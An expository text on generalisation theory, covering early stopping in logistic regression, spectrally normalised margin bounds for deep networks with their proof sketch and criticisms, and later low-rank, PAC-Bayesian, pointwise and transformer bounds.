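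Gradient descent starts with the weight vector w at zero and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the average logistic loss. If it never stops, the weights grow without limit, as AdaBoost's do on a sample it can fit. The direction of w converges to that of the linear classifier with the largest minimum margin, normalised by the Euclidean length of w. The table compares this limit with gradient descent stopped at a suitable time.

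| | Stopped | Never stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess logistic risk | converges to 0 as n grows | infinite |
| Mean squared error of the estimated probabilities | converges to 0 as n grows | stays above a positive constant |
| Examples needed for a small excess classification error | polynomially many, under weak conditions | at least exponentially many, for a broad class of problems |

The first two results for the unstopped case hold because the weights keep growing. Once the direction of w has settled, the scores grow in proportion to the length of w. A fixed fraction of new examples receive scores with the wrong sign, and their logistic losses grow without limit. The estimated probabilities all approach 0 or 1.

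Stopping works by keeping the weights small. For any fixed vector u, a small enough step size η₀ guarantees that after t steps

‖w_t − u‖²/(2η₀t) + (training loss of w_t) ≤ (training loss of u) + ‖u‖²/(2η₀t).

As long as the training loss of w_t is at least that of u, the distance from w_t to u is at most ‖u‖, so w_t is at most twice as long as u. If gradient descent stops when its training loss first falls to that of w\*, it has a low training loss and weights of limited length, so the Rademacher bound for linear functions applies. If w\* has finite length, the excess logistic risk is at most of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. If its length is infinite, the proof uses a truncated version of w\* that includes more directions as n grows.

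For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so the excess classification error is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic risk. An excess risk of order n^(−1/2) therefore gives an excess error of order at most n^(−1/4). A second theorem uses local Rademacher complexity to improve the rate when w\* has finite length. For example, with D features of equal variance and a w\* of fixed length, the excess logistic risk falls from order √(D/n) to D/n, again up to logarithmic factors.

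Classification error does not depend on the length of w, so infinite logistic risk does not imply a high classification error. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate lower bound on the excess classification error of any linear classifier that fits all the training labels. They assume that the number of independent directions is of order n ln n and that the true score depends on only a few of them. Under these assumptions, the excess error is at least of order 1/√(ln n) with high probability.

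If all constants are 1 and we ignore the logarithmic factors in the stopped case, the rate n^(−1/4) implies that reaching an excess error of 0.1 takes 10,000 examples with stopping. Without stopping, a classifier that fits every label needs about 10⁴³ examples. The lower bound behind this second figure still allows the error to converge to the Bayes error, though very slowly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the largest-margin classifier can stay above a positive constant.

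They also ran an example with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples. The logistic risk and the classification error on new data were low at a suitable stopping time and higher once gradient descent had fitted all the labels.

The suitable stopping time depends on w\*, which the user does not know, so the theorems describe a well-tuned stopping time but give no rule for finding it. In this respect they offer less than the n^(1−ε) rule for AdaBoost, though their rates are much better.

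Early stopping also has much the same effect as an explicit penalty on the weights. Wu and colleagues compare w_t, the weights after t steps, with the vector that minimises the training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2η₀t). The angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the minimiser. These bounds hold at every t for any smooth convex loss. They add some precision to Bartlett's suggestion in the 1990s that weight decay and early stopping help for the same reason.

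The lower bound covers only linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, so it does not conflict with the simulations by Mease and Wyner, in which AdaBoost combined trees. It also does not rule out that largest-margin linear classifiers predict well in other settings. Several authors have proved that these classifiers can do so under particular assumptions about the inputs, even when they fit noisy training labels.

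## Margin bounds for deep networks

Once a deep network fits its training labels, its weights can keep growing, as they do in logistic regression, and its margins grow with them. A margin bound therefore has to divide the margin by a measure of the weights' size. The bounds of the 1990s used sums of absolute weights, which become very large in wide, deep networks. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) used matrix norms instead and proved a bound that covers ReLU networks with any number of classes.

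### Raw and normalised margins

With several classes, the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Each layer of a deep network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a ReLU.

In a ReLU network with no bias terms, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction, because max(0, 10z) = 10 max(0, z). Doing this in every layer of a five-layer network multiplies the margins by 100,000.

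The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. So if K is the product of the layers' spectral norms, moving the input by a distance t moves the scores by at most Kt. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies both K and the margins by ten, which leaves the margin divided by K unchanged.

This ratio also limits how easily a predicted label can change. Moving an input by a distance t changes the margin by at most 2Kt, so an example with margin γ keeps its label unless its input moves by at least γ/(2K). In a small test by Bartlett and colleagues, random noise changed the predicted label in 5.86 per cent of cases for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, but in only 0.04 per cent for images with high margins.

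### The 2017 theorem

Consider a network with L layers and weight matrices A₁, …, A_L. The nonlinear function in layer i has Lipschitz constant ρᵢ, which is 1 for ReLUs, and equals 0 at 0. Before training, we choose a reference matrix Mᵢ for each layer. It can be zero, the initial weights, or the identity matrix for a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their inputs. The theorem uses two measures of each layer:

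- sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ.
- bᵢ is the (2,1) norm of the transpose of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. To compute it, take the Euclidean distance between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values, and add up these distances over the layer's units.

If a layer has two units with incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), for example, then s = 4, and b = 3 + 4 = 7 when the reference matrix is zero. The spectral complexity of the network is

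S = (ρ₁s₁ × … × ρ_L s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs, and let W be the largest width of any layer, including the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + c [‖X‖ S ln W/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)],

where c hides constants and further logarithmic factors. If every input has length r, then ‖X‖ = r√n, and the main term is of order rS/(γ√n).

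The width appears explicitly only in a logarithm, and the number of classes does not appear at all, though both can affect the norms. Suppose a network has five layers, each a 1,000 by 1,000 orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so every sᵢ is 1. With zero reference matrices, every bᵢ is 1,000, so S is 5^1.5 × 1,000, or about 11,200. With inputs of length 1, γ = 0.5, and constants and logarithms left out, the main term falls to 1 only with 500 million examples, a hundred times the number of weights.

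The bound is much tighter for a network that stays close to its reference matrices. If the incoming weights of each unit are 0.01 away from an orthogonal reference and the spectral norms stay near 1, S is about 112, and the same term falls to 1 with 50,000 examples. But the constants and logarithms in the proof multiply the term by about 5,900 at that sample size, so the bound is too large to be useful even for this network.

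This bound improves on the older ones by using the product of the layers' spectral norms. In a dense orthogonal matrix of this size, the absolute weights into a unit add up to about 25. The product of these sums over five layers, which appears in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound, is about ten million, while the product of the spectral norms is 1. The second factor in S offsets part of this gain.

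### How the proof works

The proof builds a finite cover of all the outputs that networks with given norms can produce on the training inputs. It starts with one layer, whose inputs form a matrix with one row per example and one column per input unit. Before the nonlinear function is applied, the outputs of each of the layer's units across the sample form a vector that is a weighted sum of these columns.

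The proof rescales every column of X to length 1 and adjusts the weights to compensate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute adjusted weights of one unit add up to at most ‖X‖ times the length of its original weight vector, so those of the whole layer add up to at most ‖X‖b. By Maurey's lemma, combining about k = ‖X‖²b²/ε² items from a list of at most 2W² then approximates the layer's output to within ε. Each item is one rescaled column, assigned to one unit, with a plus or minus sign. The logarithm of the cover's size is therefore at most about k ln(2W²). A nonzero reference matrix shifts the set of outputs, which does not change the size of its cover.

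Next, the proof follows the error through the network. If the approximation entering layer i is off by e, the output of that layer is off by at most

ρᵢsᵢe + ρᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the new error from approximating the layer's own weights. Later layers magnify each error by at most their Lipschitz constants.

For every member of the cover of the earlier layers, the proof builds a new cover of the next layer. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose the total error may be at most ε, and layer i uses a share αᵢ of it. With K now standing for the product of all the ρᵢsᵢ, the logarithm of the full cover's size is at most

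(‖X‖²K² ln(2W²)/ε²) × [(b₁/s₁)²/α₁² + … + (b_L/s_L)²/α_L²].

The sum in brackets is smallest when the shares are proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and it then equals the cube of Σ(bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). If two layers have ratios of 1 and 8, for example, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 make the sum 125, compared with 260 for equal shares. The unusual exponents in S come from this choice of shares, which makes the logarithm of the cover's size ‖X‖²S² ln(2W²)/ε².

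Dudley's entropy integral bounds the Rademacher complexity by integrating the square root of the logarithm of the covering number over the scale ε. Since this square root is proportional to 1/ε, the integral adds only a factor of order ln n. The ramp loss of the multiclass margin has Lipschitz constant 2/γ, so the complexity is of order ‖X‖S/(γn), apart from logarithms. The usual margin argument then gives the bound for fixed limits on the norms, and a union bound over a grid of possible norms and thresholds extends it to all networks and all γ.

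The number of units does not appear in the bound because the proof covers a whole layer at once. Earlier proofs covered the units one by one.

### The lower bound

Bartlett and colleagues also show that any bound of this kind must depend on the product of spectral norms. For ReLU networks with one output and spectral norms whose product is at most r, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times ‖X‖r/n. The published statement omits the division by n, which the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity requires. The proof reduces the problem to linear functions, which such networks can represent.

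The product of the weight matrices' norms cannot be replaced by the norm of the matrices' product. For example, if a network's first layer maps x to x and −x, and its second layer adds them, the product of the two matrices is zero, but with ReLUs between the layers the network computes |x|.

The lower bound does not include the second factor in S, so for the five orthogonal layers it is more than 10,000 times smaller than the upper bound. It also concerns the whole class of networks, and a trained network may do much better than the worst member of its class.

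### Experiments with AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. They kept the step size at 0.01 and removed weight decay and all other regularisation. They used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, the gap between test and training error correlated closely with the product of spectral norms over the course of training, for both true and random labels. The Euclidean length of the weights did not track the gap. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins gave a curve that declined.

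They then compared whole distributions of margins, dividing each margin by S‖X‖/n. If one distribution lies further to the right than another, the theorem gives it a lower bound, apart from logarithms. Before this normalisation, the margins for true and random CIFAR-10 labels looked similar. Afterwards the comparisons were as follows:

| Training data | Normalised margins |
| --- | --- |
| MNIST, true labels | far to the right of CIFAR-10 |
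| CIFAR-10, true labels | to the right of CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| CIFAR-100, true labels | about the same as CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| MNIST, random labels | slightly to the left of CIFAR-10 with random labels |

The order of the normalised margins broadly matches the difficulty of the tasks. Many methods reach about 1 per cent test error on MNIST, while the unregularised network had a large test error on CIFAR-100. The margin distributions also settled during training, although the weights kept growing. Unlike a VC bound, the normalised margins separate true from random labels. This is real progress, but the evidence comes from one architecture and a few datasets. The experiments test how the normalised margins rank problems, and the paper does not present the bound as an estimate of the error.

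Adding weight decay did not visibly improve the normalised margins on CIFAR-10, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that it reduced test error only a little. The normalised margins probably did not improve because weight decay mainly shrinks all the weights together, so the margins and the product of norms fall by the same factor and their ratio does not change. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a penalty that increases the normalised margins.

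### Criticisms from 2019 and 2020

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested how such bounds change with the sample size n in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on samples of MNIST, and stopped when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With more examples, the weights moved further from their starting values. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.4), but the 2017 bound and a similar one rose roughly as n^0.7, so they cannot explain why the error fell with more data.

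Their second criticism applies to uniform convergence in general. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, summarises it as a proof that in some settings with more parameters than examples, every uniform convergence bound is vacuous. A simplified version of the 2019 example uses a linear classifier. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.0224 times the label, and 100,000 noise coordinates that together form a vector of length about 1. The learner multiplies each of 1,000 training inputs by its label and sums the results, which amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero.

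On a new input, the informative coordinate contributes 0.5 to the margin and the noise contributes about 0.1 in either direction, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a million new inputs. On a training input, the noise adds about 1 more to the margin, because the weight vector contains that same noise.

Reversing the noise in every training input, while leaving the informative coordinates unchanged, gives a sample that is just as likely as the original. The noise now contributes −1 instead of 1 to each margin, so every margin is about −0.5 and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. A uniform convergence bound must hold on a typical sample for every classifier that the algorithm could have learned from another typical sample. It must therefore allow a difference of almost 100 percentage points between sample error and true error, even though the algorithm nearly always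 produces an excellent classifier. The margin bound for linear functions also fails here, because its complexity term is 1.6 when γ is 1.5, the typical training margin.

To defend uniform convergence against this example, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed in 2020 to bound the error of a related classifier instead of the learned one. In the simplified example, this could be the classifier that ignores the noise coordinates. It is a single fixed rule, so its sample error is a reliable estimate of its true error, and it almost always agrees with the learned classifier on new inputs. However, the analyst has to know which part of the weights is noise.

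Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro argued in the same year that a bound need only cover functions that fit the sample perfectly. They showed that such a bound can explain low error in a linear regression problem where ordinary uniform convergence fails. The reversal argument does not apply to such a bound, because the learned classifier does not fit the reversed sample.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang and coauthors tested whether more than 40 measures ranked convolutional networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. They trained more than 10,000 networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and stopped each at the same training loss. Many norm-based measures, including ones built from spectral norms, correlated weakly or negatively with the gap. Measures of how much random changes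 to the weights affect the training loss did better.

These results are evidence against using spectral complexity to explain why one set of training choices works better than another. They do not refute the 2017 theorem, since a valid upper bound can still rank networks badly. Dziugaite and coauthors replied later in 2020 that averaging over many settings can hide both the failures and the successes of a measure. They recommended judging each measure by its performance across individual settings. The norm-based measures still do poorly under this stricter test.

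Researchers have since mostly accepted the main point raised in these disputes, and have tried to replace worst-case products of norms with quantities that reflect how a trained network behaves.

### Low-rank networks

A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and the stretching factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The weight matrices of trained networks often have many singular values close to zero. Weight decay favours such solutions in deep networks without nonlinear functions, because minimising the sum of the squared weights over L layers has the same effect as penalising the sum of the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, this sum approaches the rank.

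Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, prove bounds that exploit approximately low-rank weight matrices. They split each matrix into two parts by applying a threshold to its singular values. The part with large singular values has low rank, so they bound its complexity by counting its free parameters. The remaining part has small norm, so a norm-based cover suffices. An index p between 0 and 2 controls the balance between the two parts in each layer, and the user can choose it after training.

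At p = 0 the product of norms disappears, apart from logarithms, and the required number of examples is of order

L × Σ (sum of the layer's input and output widths) × (rank of the layer).

For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, this is 500,000, compared with 25 million for a bound that counts all the weights. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier ones. On MNIST, Ledent and colleagues encouraged low rank by adding four linear layers before each nonlinear hidden layer and using strong weight decay. They dropped constants and logarithms from every bound they plotted, so the plots compare growth but give no guarantees. They acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks without heavy optimisation of the bound itself.

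Sparse connections can also tighten a bound. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Ledent and colleagues describe a 2023 bound by Tomer Galanti and coauthors that uses this fact to avoid counting repeated copies of a filter. The bound contains a product of Frobenius norms, each the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, and still grows exponentially with depth unless each filter covers a single position.

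### Noise in the weights

The PAC-Bayesian approach measures how much random noise can be added to a network's weights without changing its scores much. If the noise usually changes no score by more than γ/4, the weights don't need to be described precisely, and the bound depends on how far the distribution of noisy weights is from one chosen before training. Neyshabur and coauthors used this approach in 2017 to derive a bound close to the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, who showed that the PAC-Bayesian bound is never better than theirs by more than logarithmic factors.

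That derivation added the same amount of noise to every weight. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows smaller noise in directions where the output is sensitive. Different assumptions about the sensitivity give bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

For networks with d layers of width h, the square of the earlier bound's main term contains d²h ln(dh), multiplied by norms and divided by γ²n. Yi and colleagues' version for networks without special structure replaces d²h ln(dh) with d²h², which makes the main term about 11 times larger for five layers of width 1,000. If only K directions in each layer matter, the factor is d²K, and with K = 10 the main term for the same network is about 29 times smaller than the earlier one. The improvement therefore depends on the network having this structure.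 Otherwise, as Yi and colleagues note, the bound is valid only in its looser form. All the versions keep a product of norms over the layers.

### A separate complexity for each network

A uniform bound assigns one complexity to a whole class. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, assign one to each trained network. They fix a probability distribution over networks before seeing the data, and measure how much of it lies within a small distance ε of the trained network. If the fraction is q, the gap between true and sample loss is at most of order

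ε + √(ln(1/q)/n),

plus a term for confidence. A network with many near-equivalents has a large q and therefore a small complexity. For a finite list of N functions with equal probabilities, 1/q is at most N, which gives the familiar union bound.

For deep networks, Li and Xu bound ln(1/q) by a quantity they call the Riemannian dimension. Each layer contributes roughly the sum of its input and output widths, multiplied by the number of directions in which its input features vary substantially. In their largest MNIST network, most hidden layers had 4,096 units, but the features in these layers varied substantially in only 12 to 59 directions.

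The table shows some of their results for networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, where the width of most hidden layers varied. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, and the training error was at most 0.0002.

| Width | Generalisation gap | 2017 spectral measure | VC measure | Riemannian dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.0205 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
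| 256 | 0.0191 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1,024 | 0.0215 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | 0.0210 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁷ |

The new measure falls as the networks get wider, while the other two rise overall, but it is still far too large to give a useful bound. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples, the bound is √(4.8 × 10⁷ / 60,000) ≈ 28, even with every constant set to 1. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the dimension was 2.6 million, which exceeds the network's 1.7 million parameters and gives a bound of about 7.

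These figures are not certified bounds either. The unconditional theorem uses features from the whole population, which the user cannot observe. A second theorem uses only the sample, but it requires a condition on the features that Li and Xu leave as an open problem. They also replaced the local sensitivities that the theorem requires with products of spectral norms, which is safe only under a further condition.

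### Transformers

Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, contain a factor C^L, where C limits how much one layer can magnify an error. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the low-rank method to these networks. After training, the user can choose a separate index p for each matrix in each layer.

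When every matrix has rank k and p is 0, the bound's main factor is L√(kN), where L is the number of layers and N is the hidden dimension. The bound is of order this factor divided by √n, where n is the number of examples. With 12 layers, a hidden dimension of 768 and full rank, the factor is about 9,200, so the bound could be informative only with more than 85 million examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. For the same network, an earlier bound would have a factor of about 130 million if C were 2 and the (2,1) norms were 768.

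Sakai and Imaizumi evaluated versions of these factors on a set of small published BERT models, an early family of language transformers. Their factors grew more slowly with depth and hidden dimension than the earlier ones. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer, and the comparison includes only the leading factors, not the complete bounds.

None of these four papers gives a useful number for the error of a standard deep network. Some other guarantees do give useful numbers. Ledent and colleagues point to bounds for compressed networks, bounds whose prior distribution depends on part of the data, and a PAC-Bayesian bound for the error of two-layer networks averaged over random weights. Norm-based bounds are meant to explain why the error is low. A user who only wants to know the error can set aside test data. With 10,000 fresh examples, the measured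 error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the network's size.

### Cross-entropy training and the ψ-transform

Most classification networks minimise cross-entropy, the multiclass logistic loss. The network exponentiates its scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities p₁, …, p_K. The loss is −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. With two classes, this is the logistic loss of the difference between the two scores, so the ψ-transform again limits the excess error to √(2ε), where ε is the excess cross-entropy on new data.

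The same limit holds for any number of classes. Let η₁, …, η_K be the true class probabilities at some input. The excess cross-entropy there is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. If the network predicts class j and the best class is i, then pⱼ ≥ pᵢ, so

ηᵢ − ηⱼ ≤ (ηᵢ − pᵢ) + (pⱼ − ηⱼ) ≤ Σ|ηₖ − pₖ| ≤ √(2D).

The last step is Pinsker's inequality. Averaging over inputs and applying Jensen's inequality gives √(2ε) again, however deep the network is.

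This guarantee can be weak for an overconfident network. Suppose all labels are certain and a two-class network gets 5 per cent of new examples wrong, with a margin of 10 in absolute value on every example. Its excess logistic risk is about 0.5, and the ψ-transform bounds its error only by 0.90. Dividing all the scores by 3.4 changes no prediction but lowers the risk to 0.20 and the bound to 0.61. If the 5 per cent came from label noise instead, so that η is always 0.95 or 0.05, the rescaled network would have no excess risk, and the ψ-transform would show that its error equals the Bayes error.

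The covering argument can help show that a trained network's excess cross-entropy is low. Because the logistic loss has Lipschitz constant 1, its average over the sample is close to its expected value when the spectral complexity is small and the sample is large. But the training problem is not convex in the weights, so SGD is not guaranteed in general to come close to the lowest training loss.

The margin bound requires large normalised margins, and Bartlett and colleagues listed as an open problem whether SGD on standard networks produces them. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li gave a partial answer in 2020 for networks whose output scales with a power of the weights, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Once gradient descent has made the logistic or cross-entropy loss small enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin keeps rising, and the direction of the weights approaches points that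 satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

Such a point need not have the largest margin, even locally. The result also assumes that training has already fitted the data, and it divides the margin by a power of the Euclidean norm of all the weights, whereas the 2017 theorem divides it by spectral complexity. In Li and Xu's experiments, SGD with momentum lowered the Riemannian dimension by orders of magnitude after an early rise. They leave a proof that common optimisers favour low-complexity networks to future research.
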